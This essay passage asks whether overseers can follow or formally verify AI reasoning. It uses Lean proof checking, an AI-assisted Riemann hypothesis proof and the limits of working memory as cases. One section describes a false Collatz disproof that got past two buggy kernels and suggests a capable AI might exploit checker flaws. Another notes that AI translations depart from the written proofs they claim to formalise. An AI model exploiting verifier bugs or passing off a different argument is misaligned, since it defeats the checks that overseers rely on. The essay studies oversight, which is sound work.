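Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) suggest in *The end of science?* that people can extend their thinking indefinitely with language, mathematics and instruments. They liken the human mind to a universal computer, which can do the work of any other computer if someone gives it the right program, and suggest that animal minds may be more like an adding machine, which can only add. They are replying to philosophers such as Colin McGinn, who hold that some problems must remain mysteries to the human mind.

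The comparison between a person and the universal machine of computing theory is strained on memory and time, because the machine has unlimited amounts of both and nothing real does. Every actual computer is too small for some programs. Deutsch's defenders answer that nobody needs infinite memory, only the ability to make more when it runs out, which is a fair reply about storage. There is also some theoretical support for the idea that a small working memory is enough, since the standard theoretical machine reads one symbol at a time and can still complete any computation. But it may need an enormous number of steps, and the theory puts no limit on how long a person would have to spend following them.

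The comparison also treats carrying out a procedure as if it were understanding. Rees makes this objection in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*. He accepts that any process is computable in principle, but not that computing something gives a person "an insightful comprehension of it". His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a short rule. The rule tests a point *c* by starting from zero, then repeatedly squaring the result and adding *c*. The point belongs to the set if the results stay bounded. A modest computer can plot the shape, but nobody who saw only the rule could picture it.

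Rees asks whether people can picture the whole Mandelbrot set, which is more than they need to follow the mathematics. A person can see exactly why the rule puts a given point inside or outside the set, and mathematicians have proved that the set is one connected piece without being able to picture all of it. Boudry and colleagues distinguish having an accurate theory of something from grasping the theory intuitively. Following lies somewhere between the two, since it requires understanding the reasons for each step but doesn't require a mental picture.

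A better example for Rees would be a clerk who works through a large neural network's arithmetic by hand. She could do every multiplication, and after some thousands of years she would reach the network's answer without knowing why it was right. Deutsch could reply that he never confused calculating with explaining, and that he claims people could find an explanation of the network. But he can't base that claim on the universality of computers, which guarantees only that the clerk can do the arithmetic. He has to rely on there being no known exception, and on his principle that nobody should accept a limit without an explanation for it.

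### Which minds are universal

A writer who began a long online discussion of this question took a position close to Deutsch's. The writer argued that an intelligent, motivated person with a laptop and enough time could grasp even concepts too large for anyone's working memory. On this view, there is no higher kind of mind than one that can learn anything, so a superintelligence would be like a very clever person who also thinks faster, remembers more and concentrates for longer.

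One critic asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asked about 80 and 90, and finally asked at what score a person becomes one. If there is a sharp boundary, the writer should be able to say roughly where it is and why ten points make such a difference. If there isn't, either nobody is a universal learner or the ability comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, another mind might have more of it than the cleverest human.

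Patel put a version of this to Deutsch. Between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't reliably total a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with brain damage. He thinks the others differ in their "software", meaning what they have learned and what they want. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, while some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly picked up languages they had never meant to speak. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, and that hardware explains this more simply. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unknown trait that affects how their parents treat them. Patel's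 explanation seems better, because Deutsch's depends on a trait nobody has identified. Deutsch could give up the point about IQ and still hold that slower learners would eventually understand quantum computing, but they might need more time than anyone has.

Another objection in the online discussion was that an ant's brain is probably a universal computer too, so universality can't be worth much. The writer replied that nobody can teach an ant how a computer works, while people invented computers. On this view, the mind's learning software is what's universal, and ants lack it. This answers the objection, but it means a mind needs good software as well as universal hardware, and software can usually be improved. A comment under *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* similarly argues that the threshold for universality is so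 low that many animals have crossed it, and that most further improvement comes from larger memories and better algorithms, neither of which has a single threshold.

It is also odd for people to declare that nothing is beyond human understanding. Participants pointed out that a chimpanzee comparing itself with an ant might have concluded that nothing was beyond chimpanzees. If there are thoughts people cannot have, we wouldn't expect to be able to list them.

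Some participants thought it made little practical difference whether people could never follow an AI's reasoning or would just need a very long time. If understanding an AI's plan took a thousand years of study, an overseer who had to approve it by Friday would be no better off than if she could never understand it. The writer who started the discussion more or less accepted this, and agreed that an AI might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human scientists centuries. For oversight, then, the useful question is how quickly tools can help people understand a plan.

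### How paper makes up for a small working memory

*A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025), which proposes AI tools to support human reasoning, describes several ways people work around the limits of working memory. They break a task into steps, pack detail into concepts, and put their thoughts into words, symbols and pictures to keep their place.

Multiplying 4,738 by 6,259 shows how much difference this makes. Someone using the school method multiplies 4,738 by 9, 5, 2 and 6. She shifts each new row one more place to the left and adds it to the total. The table shows what she must remember just before the last single-digit multiplication in each row, assuming she forgets each digit as soon as she no longer needs it.

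| Multiplying by | Total so far | Row so far | Carry | Digits still needed from the two numbers | Digits held in the head | Digits held with paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 642 | 6 | 4738 and 6259 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 42,642 | 690 | 3 | 4738 and 625 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 279,542 | 476 | 1 | 4738 and 62 | 16 | 3 |
| 6 | 1,227,142 | 428 | 4 | 4 and 6 | 13 | 3 |

Without paper, she must hold up to sixteen digits in her head and remember where each one belongs, the kind of link that Oberauer's students lost. Imbo, Vandierendonck and Vergauwe, who study carrying in multiplication, explain that each carry requires a person to store an extra digit in working memory and retrieve it later. If the digit is lost, the answer is wrong. Trouble with carrying is one of the most common causes of errors in mental arithmetic. Someone practised in mental arithmetic would group the digits and choose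 a better order of work, but most people would fail well before the second row.

With paper, she has to keep at most three digits in mind at a time, two digits and a carry, because everything else is written on the page. Her working memory is no larger than before, but each step now fits within it. The tradeoff is that she has to take many steps: sixteen single-digit multiplications, the carries, and then the additions that give 29,655,142.

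She can also follow why the method works. Since 6,259 is 6,000 + 200 + 50 + 9, the answer is the sum of four easier products, and the shifts to the left stand for the missing zeros. Many people multiply correctly without knowing this. Paper is enough for them to carry out the method, but they also need the explanation to follow it.

A good notation can reduce how much people have to learn and keep in mind. *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* describes written numbers as represented partly in the mind and partly in the world outside it, and argues that their form determines how well people perform numerical tasks. In it, De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm compare several systems, including Roman numerals, Greek letters and binary digits. In Greek letters, 3 × 4 = 12 is γ × δ = ιβ, and 30 × 4 = 120 is λ × δ = ρκ. A Greek pupil had to learn that these facts were related, whereas anyone who reads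 our numerals can see it from the extra zeros. Binary needs only a tiny multiplication table, but 4,738 becomes 1001010000010, which is harder to keep in mind.

Diagrams let people use their eyes in place of memory. If all A are B and no C are B, it may take a moment to work out that no C are A. The conclusion is plain in a diagram that shows A as a circle inside B and C as a circle outside B.

Computers can take over steps that are too numerous to do by hand. As Boudry and colleagues observe, no scientist could model the Earth's climate unaided, so scientists rely on mathematical models and computers. A scientist can follow the equations and the reasons for choosing them, but she doesn't follow the billions of sums. She trusts the computer with those, and is usually right to, because each is a simple operation she understands.

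People also divide the work. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community does. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls it a prejudice to think that only individuals can understand things. He may be right, but a group's understanding is less useful to an overseer than following the reasoning herself, because she has to take most of it on trust. Dividing the work also helps less when the parts of a problem affect one another. The doctor could give three of her thirty entries to each of ten colleagues, but the reasons for the system's answer lie in how the entries modify one another, and someone would still have to put those interactions together.

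New concepts probably help most with a wide step, because they turn many parts into one, as in the repackaging that Arnold calls distillation. People can also build one concept on another. Boudry and colleagues trace how Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it with the solar system, which had once seemed bizarre. Newton had made the orbits easier to grasp by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. The comparison with the atom was wrong in important ways, but physics students still learn it and then study its failures on the way to quantum theory. At first they have to trust the mathematics. Experts, though, can often tell what sort of result to expect before they calculate it, and sense that a conclusion is mistaken even when they can't say why.

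### Time, cost and someone to devise the explanation

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, who had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since. So they put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who must show that no possible combination of tools, present or future, would bring people closer to understanding a supposed mystery. Nobody is likely to show this, but the example also suggests that people might need 40,000 years to understand some things.

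They expect the limit of human knowledge to be more like a swamp than a wall. Progress would become slower and more expensive, with no definite point at which it had to stop. They even allow that some theories may one day work without anyone being able to grasp them. A swamp is much better than a wall for science, because researchers can keep going, but it may be nearly as bad for an overseer. If the doctor needed a week with diagrams and colleagues to follow one of the system's answers, and it gave her forty a day, she would follow almost none of them.

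Deutsch's own statements allow for this. Scientific American's *Is science infinite* reports his view that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", which leaves open how long understanding might take. He also told Patel that having unlimited horizons "does not guarantee that we will get anywhere". His argument is a good reason to reject the idea that some reasoning must always be impossible for people to follow, but it is little guide to how much they will follow in practice.

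Somebody also has to devise the explanation. A child can learn long multiplication in a few weeks because other people spent centuries developing the numerals and the method. As with Halford's puzzle about the days of the week, the hard part is finding the right translation, and an AI's wide step may not have one yet. The AI might write one itself, quickly and cheaply, but the overseer would then have to judge whether it gives the system's actual reasons for acting or a simpler argument for the same conclusion that leaves out the factors that mattered.

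## The case that reasoning can be checked without being followed

An overseer who can't judge an AI's explanation may not need one. People who take this view point out that checking a result is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding the two factors of 8,051 is harder than multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm them. If people can check an AI's conclusions in a similar way, a small, trusted program could certify reasoning that nobody understands, however many considerations the AI combined in a single step.

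Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest. The Fields medalist Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about a long proof of his own. Johan Commelin led a team that checked it with Lean, a program in which people write proofs as code that a computer can check. The proof needed only minor corrections, and Lean's developers (2026) say the team verified and simplified it without fully understanding it.

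### How a proof assistant works

About a hundred years ago the mathematician David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a proof, which Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, sets out. A proof is a list of statements. Each must either be an axiom, which everyone accepts at the start, or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule: if the list already contains *A* and "if *A* then *B*", the next line may be *B*. For example, part of a proof might run:

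1. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is divisible by 2.
2. 12 is divisible by 4.
3. 12 is divisible by 2.

A checker tests line 3 by comparing it with the two lines above. This doesn't require knowing what division is or why anyone wanted the result. The step relates only three statements, however hard the whole proof was to find.

Lean uses a different system of logic, called type theory, but its steps are similar. A proof of "if *A* then *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. When someone applies the function, Lean checks that the input is a proof of *A*. People and AI systems usually write larger steps, which Lean expands into small ones. A program called the kernel then checks every small step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". Even if a proof's author is careless or dishonest,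 a working kernel will reject the proof if any step fails.

Users therefore have to trust the axioms and the kernel. They must also check for themselves that the formal statement, the line of code that the proof is supposed to establish, means what they think it means, because the kernel can't check this. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A version written in Lean for all "natural numbers" is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

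That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

Until recently, the main obstacle to checking proofs this way was the labour of writing them out. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI systems can now write formal proofs much faster than people can read them.

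### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*), which equals 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + … when *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out, which is why the hypothesis became perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

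On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. The release consisted of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Alpöge had tried to produce a written version, which passed 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the fact that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. He thought it would be inappropriate to post it.

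He also admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So probably no person, including him, could follow the whole proof when he released it.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had full confidence in it. (Mathlib is Lean's main library, with nearly 300,000 theorems that other proofs can cite.) Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies that the proof passes four tests, which Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

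1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and depends only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
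4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted the raw proof, and so did several independent kernels in different programming languages.

The third test guards against a library that changes the meaning of a word in the theorem, for instance by using an easier definition of ζ. One of the two programs was Comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, a user gives it a "challenge" file with the theorem but no proof, a "solution" file, and a list of the axioms the solution may use.

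Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted every file, and an independent kernel called nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on.

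Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford happened to post Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. Experts who could read Masullo's proof still didn't know after months whether it was right, while the 17-million-line proof that nobody could read took about a day to certify.

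### Faulty kernels and misleading statements

The communities used several kernels because a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old copy of it had a different bug, and both kernels accepted the false proof. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

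In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as evidence that independent kernels add little. He has long experience with proof assistants and knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that the first had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start when the first one breaks down. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that the up-to-date version of nanoda no longer had its bug. Both points are fair, but the episode should worry anyone who plans to use a checker on a capable AI. A system that tries hard to get proofs accepted may find flaws in one checker, or in two at once. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

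But a kernel is small enough for people to strengthen. By October Lean had a new kernel, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program might still have bugs. His colleagues therefore made a version in Rust, con-ron, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

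Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under close human supervision. So one of the kernels that approved the Riemann proof came from the same family of AI models as the proof. That would be a serious problem if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel had checked the consistency proof, and other people had written several of the other kernels. Anyone who doubts the Riemann proof on this ground has to suppose that it exploits a flaw in every kernel that approved it.

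People still have to read the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis and its generalizations, it is about twenty lines long, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. Mathlib's version is that every zero of ζ has real part ½, leaving aside the negative even numbers and the point 1. Without the clause about even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

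The first formal version of the hypothesis lacked the clause about 1, which was added after Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. If Mathlib's construction had happened to give 0 at 1, the first version would have been trivially false. It gives about −0.977, so the clause turned out to make no difference.

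Other statements require far more reading. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In such cases a person has to follow thousands of lines of definitions to know what a proof establishes.

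People can also assume too much when a result comes with Lean code. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a hurried reader might easily think so. The doctor with thirty entries from a patient's record has no formal statement to give a proof assistant.

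### Shortening and explaining the proof

Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, again working with Claude, released a far shorter version on 25 November that proves the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The next day Rubinstein reported that the compact edition had passed all his checks, including tests by six kernels. The table shows how long a person would take to read each version at ten seconds a line.

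| Version | Lines | Reading time | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,000,000 | 47,000 hours | 23 years |
| Readable rewrite | 300,000 | 830 hours | 21 weeks |
| Compact rewrite | 76,000 | 210 hours | 5 weeks |

These times are for reading alone. Understanding the proof would take longer, because many lines refer to Mathlib theorems that a reader might have to look up, and one line can stand for many kernel steps. Even so, in five days a proof that would have taken most of a career to read became one that a determined specialist could read in a few months.

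In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that how easy a proof is to understand depends largely on its length, once it can use a shared library of definitions. An AI may write a needlessly long proof because it repeats the same pattern many times without defining it, which would explain why such large savings are possible. The compact rewrite is less than 1/200 the length of the original, which fits this account well. But readers need more than brevity, since the readable edition is four times as long as the compact one.

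Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November it had 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader who accepts the thirteen can follow the rest, but still has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

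The overall plan is easier to grasp. In *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026), Bartosz Naskręcki divides the proof into fourteen components and summarises it in three stages. The arithmetic stage, which contains almost all the difficulty, shows that certain sums over primes stay below a bound throughout stretches of the number line arbitrarily far out. The second stage shows that a zero of ζ to the right of the line with real part ½ would make the sums exceed that bound, so no such zero exists. The third stage uses the fact that zeros other than −2, −4 and so on come in pairs placed symmetrically about the line. Since none lies to the right, none lies to the left, and they must all be on the line.

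On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide, but it too leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. On the day of the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted, according to Torres, that it would take years to distil the proof's ideas. The proof was shortened faster than that might suggest, but twelve days after the release nobody had yet published a full explanation of the arithmetic stage that people could read without relying on Lean.

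The proof is hard to follow because it is long and its ideas are unfamiliar. Alpöge's example of an unfamiliar idea involves theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Number theorists might ordinarily use one or a few. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* of them, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

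The case doesn't by itself show that any step was too wide for people. Every step that the kernel tests is tiny, and a patient person could check any one of them. The Lean code doesn't record whether Claude considered many things together when it thought of using √*X* lifts or tried ideas one at a time until something worked. If Claude did take wide steps, it later replaced them with narrow ones, at least for this theorem. Someone could check every narrow step without following the proof, because they might not see how the steps lead to the conclusion.

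### Written proofs that differ from their Lean versions

An AI company can publish a paper for people to read along with a Lean proof for computers to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two may not contain the same argument, although readers will naturally assume that they do.

One of their examples needs only school algebra. It is true that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but the written proof they supplied was wrong. The proof used the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and relied on both factors never being negative, although *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, and the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone told only that Lean had accepted the translation would probably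 conclude that the written proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important result. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, as a paper and in Lean, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. The paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. The paper adds up terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is just fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. The paper also bounds the effect of pressure, and there the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

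Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. But they say the code is no evidence for the argument in the paper. An AI translating a proof typically revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks whether the attempt proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original reasoning. If the written argument has a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

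An overseer who wants both a guarantee and an explanation may have a correct theorem and a persuasive account of why it holds, and wrongly assume that the guarantee for the theorem also covers the account. Torres notes that Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof. The problem could return as people write explanations of his proof, especially if they use AI, and experts will need to check those explanations in the ordinary way.

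Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is working out whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do for every program. But their result is about all possible texts, and it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing one paper with one Lean proof, as they did themselves.

### The objection that a proof should give understanding

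Many mathematicians are unhappy with proofs that nobody understands, even when they don't doubt the results. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas, but AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything. They grant that the Lean proof "secures certainty", but they call the result an answer rather than a solution, which would also have to be intelligible.

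*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* also makes a different argument. Readers of an ordinary proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because they can in principle go through the proof themselves. No reader can go through 17 million lines of Lean. This objection matters more for oversight because it concerns whether people should believe the result, as well as how much they get out of it. But people don't have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for this result either. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernels, and dozens of people compiled the code within a day. They do have to trust the kernels, the hardware and the people who vetted the statement. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on one another outside their own specialities, and that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. For a very long argument, trusting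 several kernels is probably safer than trusting a few tired referees.

The best-known protest came before the Riemann proof, on 11 September 2026, when Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists issued *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

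Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that standards of proof have changed many times. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

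Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, is closer to the medallists but reaches a practical conclusion. He argues that if proofs no longer show that anyone has understood something, universities should give separate credit for "motivated explanations", which make clear why an argument takes the course it does.

The medallists, Nguyen and Sanderson could all accept that correctness and understanding are separate goods, and that a result can have one before the other. Tao separates the two in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which lists three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. The first, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, has a proof that people can read. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, has a clear strategy but still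 needs a properly written paper. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean. All three had Lean proofs, so the order reflects how well people could follow them, not how likely they were to be true.

How much it matters that people can't follow a proof depends on what they want to do with the result. In the 1970s the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were proved, a programmer could rely on the test without reading the proof, but a number theorist who hoped to extend the proof to other functions would have to know why it works.

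## Whether a large reasoning step can always be broken into small ones

Lean's kernel checks only narrow steps, so the Riemann proof ended up in pieces that a person could judge one at a time. If people could divide every wide step like this, they would need only more time to follow an AI, not a larger working memory. Deutsch's view depends on something like this. Fairly simple mathematics shows that the division is always possible, so anyone who expects AI to reason beyond people has to think that some useful steps would take too long to follow once divided. The disagreement is about whether such steps exist, and about whether a person who has worked through all the narrow steps has understood the wide one.

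### Weighted sums, parity and arbitrary tables

Suppose a step takes *n* yes-or-no factors and gives a yes-or-no answer. The doctor's decision whether to start the drug is a step of this kind if each of the thirty entries is either in the patient's record or not.

The step might be a weighted sum, in which each entry is worth some number of points and the answer is no if the total reaches ten. All thirty entries count, but the doctor can keep a running total and forget each entry once she has added its points.

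Parity, meaning whether the number of yeses is odd, can be worked out in small steps, though it looks much harder. Suppose a stairwell has thirty switches and a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Someone who knows the positions of twenty-nine switches has learned nothing about the lamp, because the thirtieth could make the number odd or even. Statistically, this is an interaction among all thirty factors, and Halford's participants were already guessing at five. Yet a child could work it out by climbing the stairs. She starts with the word "even" and changes to the other word at every switch that is up. If the first five switches are up, down, up, up and down, she says odd, odd, even, odd, odd. At each switch she has to consider only her last word and that switch's position.

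A step can therefore be easy to divide even when every factor in it interacts with every other. The doctor had difficulty because each entry mattered only in combination with others, but we can't tell from this alone whether she could find something like the child's running tally.

She could not do this with an arbitrary table, which lists every combination of the factors and gives an answer for each, with no more pattern than a series of coin tosses. Five factors make 32 rows, and thirty make more than a billion. A short tally would not be enough, because any detail she drops about the earlier factors might change how the later ones affect the answer.

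### Exchanging width for length

*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026), an economic model of how people reason with limited working memory, gives a simple example. Ms Lodge will rent a house if it is urban and close to cafés, or if it is suburban and has a garden. The decision involves three factors, but she can think about only two things at once. She first asks whether the house is a "good urban house", meaning urban and close to cafés. Then she asks whether it is a "good suburban house", meaning suburban with a garden. Each of these questions relates two things, as does her last, which is whether either description applies. If one does, she rents the house.

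The same method works on any yes-or-no function. The reasoner picks one factor, works out what the answer would be if that factor were a yes and what it would be if it were a no, then uses the factor to choose between the two results. Each of the two smaller problems has one factor fewer, and the same method divides it again, until only questions about two things remain. So a reasoner can always replace a step that considers many things at once with a longer series of steps that each consider only a few. Digital computers depend on this, since their chips consist of very simple circuits with a few inputs each. An AI that runs on such chips has already divided its large steps into small ones, though the small ones probably wouldn't mean anything to a reader.

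In Akerlof and colleagues' model, a reasoner with one place in working memory can deduce nothing new, because deduction requires connecting at least two things. A reasoner with two places can deduce everything that follows from the data, provided it has a concept for every intermediate result it needs. They conclude that concepts and working memory can substitute for each other.

Breaking a large step into smaller ones also requires concepts for the intermediate results. Suppose Mr Stitch is choosing between a suit that scores 10 for quality and 3 for fit and another that scores 2 and 8. With four places in working memory, he could compare the suits in one step. With two, he has to work out that the first suit is eight points better in quality and five points worse in fit, then combine these results. He needs concepts for those exact differences, and he will need different ones for the next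 pair of suits. If he can have only two such concepts, he does best with "better quality" and "better fit", which settle the choice only when he doesn't have to weigh an advantage in one against an advantage in the other. Someone with a small working memory therefore needs a large stock of concepts, or has to leave some questions unanswered.

### How long the small steps take

Dividing a problem one factor at a time doubles the number of smaller problems with each factor. Cleverer methods save some of this work, but in 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that they can't save much for most functions. His counting argument was about electrical switching circuits, but it also applies to operations on two inputs.

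A table for *n* factors has 2ⁿ rows. Each row holds a yes or a no, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different tables, or about 4.3 billion for five factors. In a recipe of *s* operations, each operation combines two inputs, which can be original factors or results of earlier operations. There are 16 yes-or-no operations on two inputs and at most (*n* + *s*)² ways to choose the inputs, so there are at most (16(*n* + *s*)²)ˢ recipes. Many of these differ only in the order of their operations. Counting those as one recipe leaves roughly *s*ˢ, apart from factors that matter little when *s* is large.

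Each recipe produces only one table. To cover most of the tables, *s*ˢ must therefore be about as large as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which means that

*s* log₂ *s* ≈ 2ⁿ, and so *s* ≈ 2ⁿ/*n*.

Some tables have much shorter recipes, such as parity, which needs only *n* − 1 operations. But there are too few short recipes for most tables to have one.

The next table compares parity with a typical arbitrary table, for a person who takes ten seconds per operation and never rests.

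| Factors | Rows | Time for parity | Operations for a typical table | Time for a typical table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1½ minutes | about 100 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3 minutes | about 52,000 | 146 hours |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 5 minutes | about 36 million | 11 years |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 6½ minutes | about 27 billion | 8,700 years |

With five factors, even an arbitrary table has only 32 rows. It fits on a sheet of paper, where anyone can find the right row and compare it with the others, so the limit Halford found at five factors no longer applies. Twenty factors would take nearly four weeks of full-time work. An overseer might accept that for one very important decision but could not do it every day. With forty factors, small steps are still guaranteed to exist, but there are too many for a person to work through.

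A person could avoid most of the operations by printing the whole table and looking up the right row, which takes only one narrow question per factor. But someone would first have to check that the rows were right, which with twenty factors would take about 2,900 hours at ten seconds a row. The table would still contain no reasons, which was Michie's complaint about the chess tables.

### Whether useful reasoning is like an arbitrary table

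Useful reasoning is unlikely to depend on an arbitrary table, because nobody can learn one from examples. Knowing some rows doesn't help a learner predict the others. A system that had studied a million patients, each with thirty yes-or-no entries, would have seen at most about one in a thousand of the possible rows and could only guess at the rest. If it is accurate on new patients, it must have picked up some regular relationship between the entries and the answer, and that regularity makes a shorter recipe possible.

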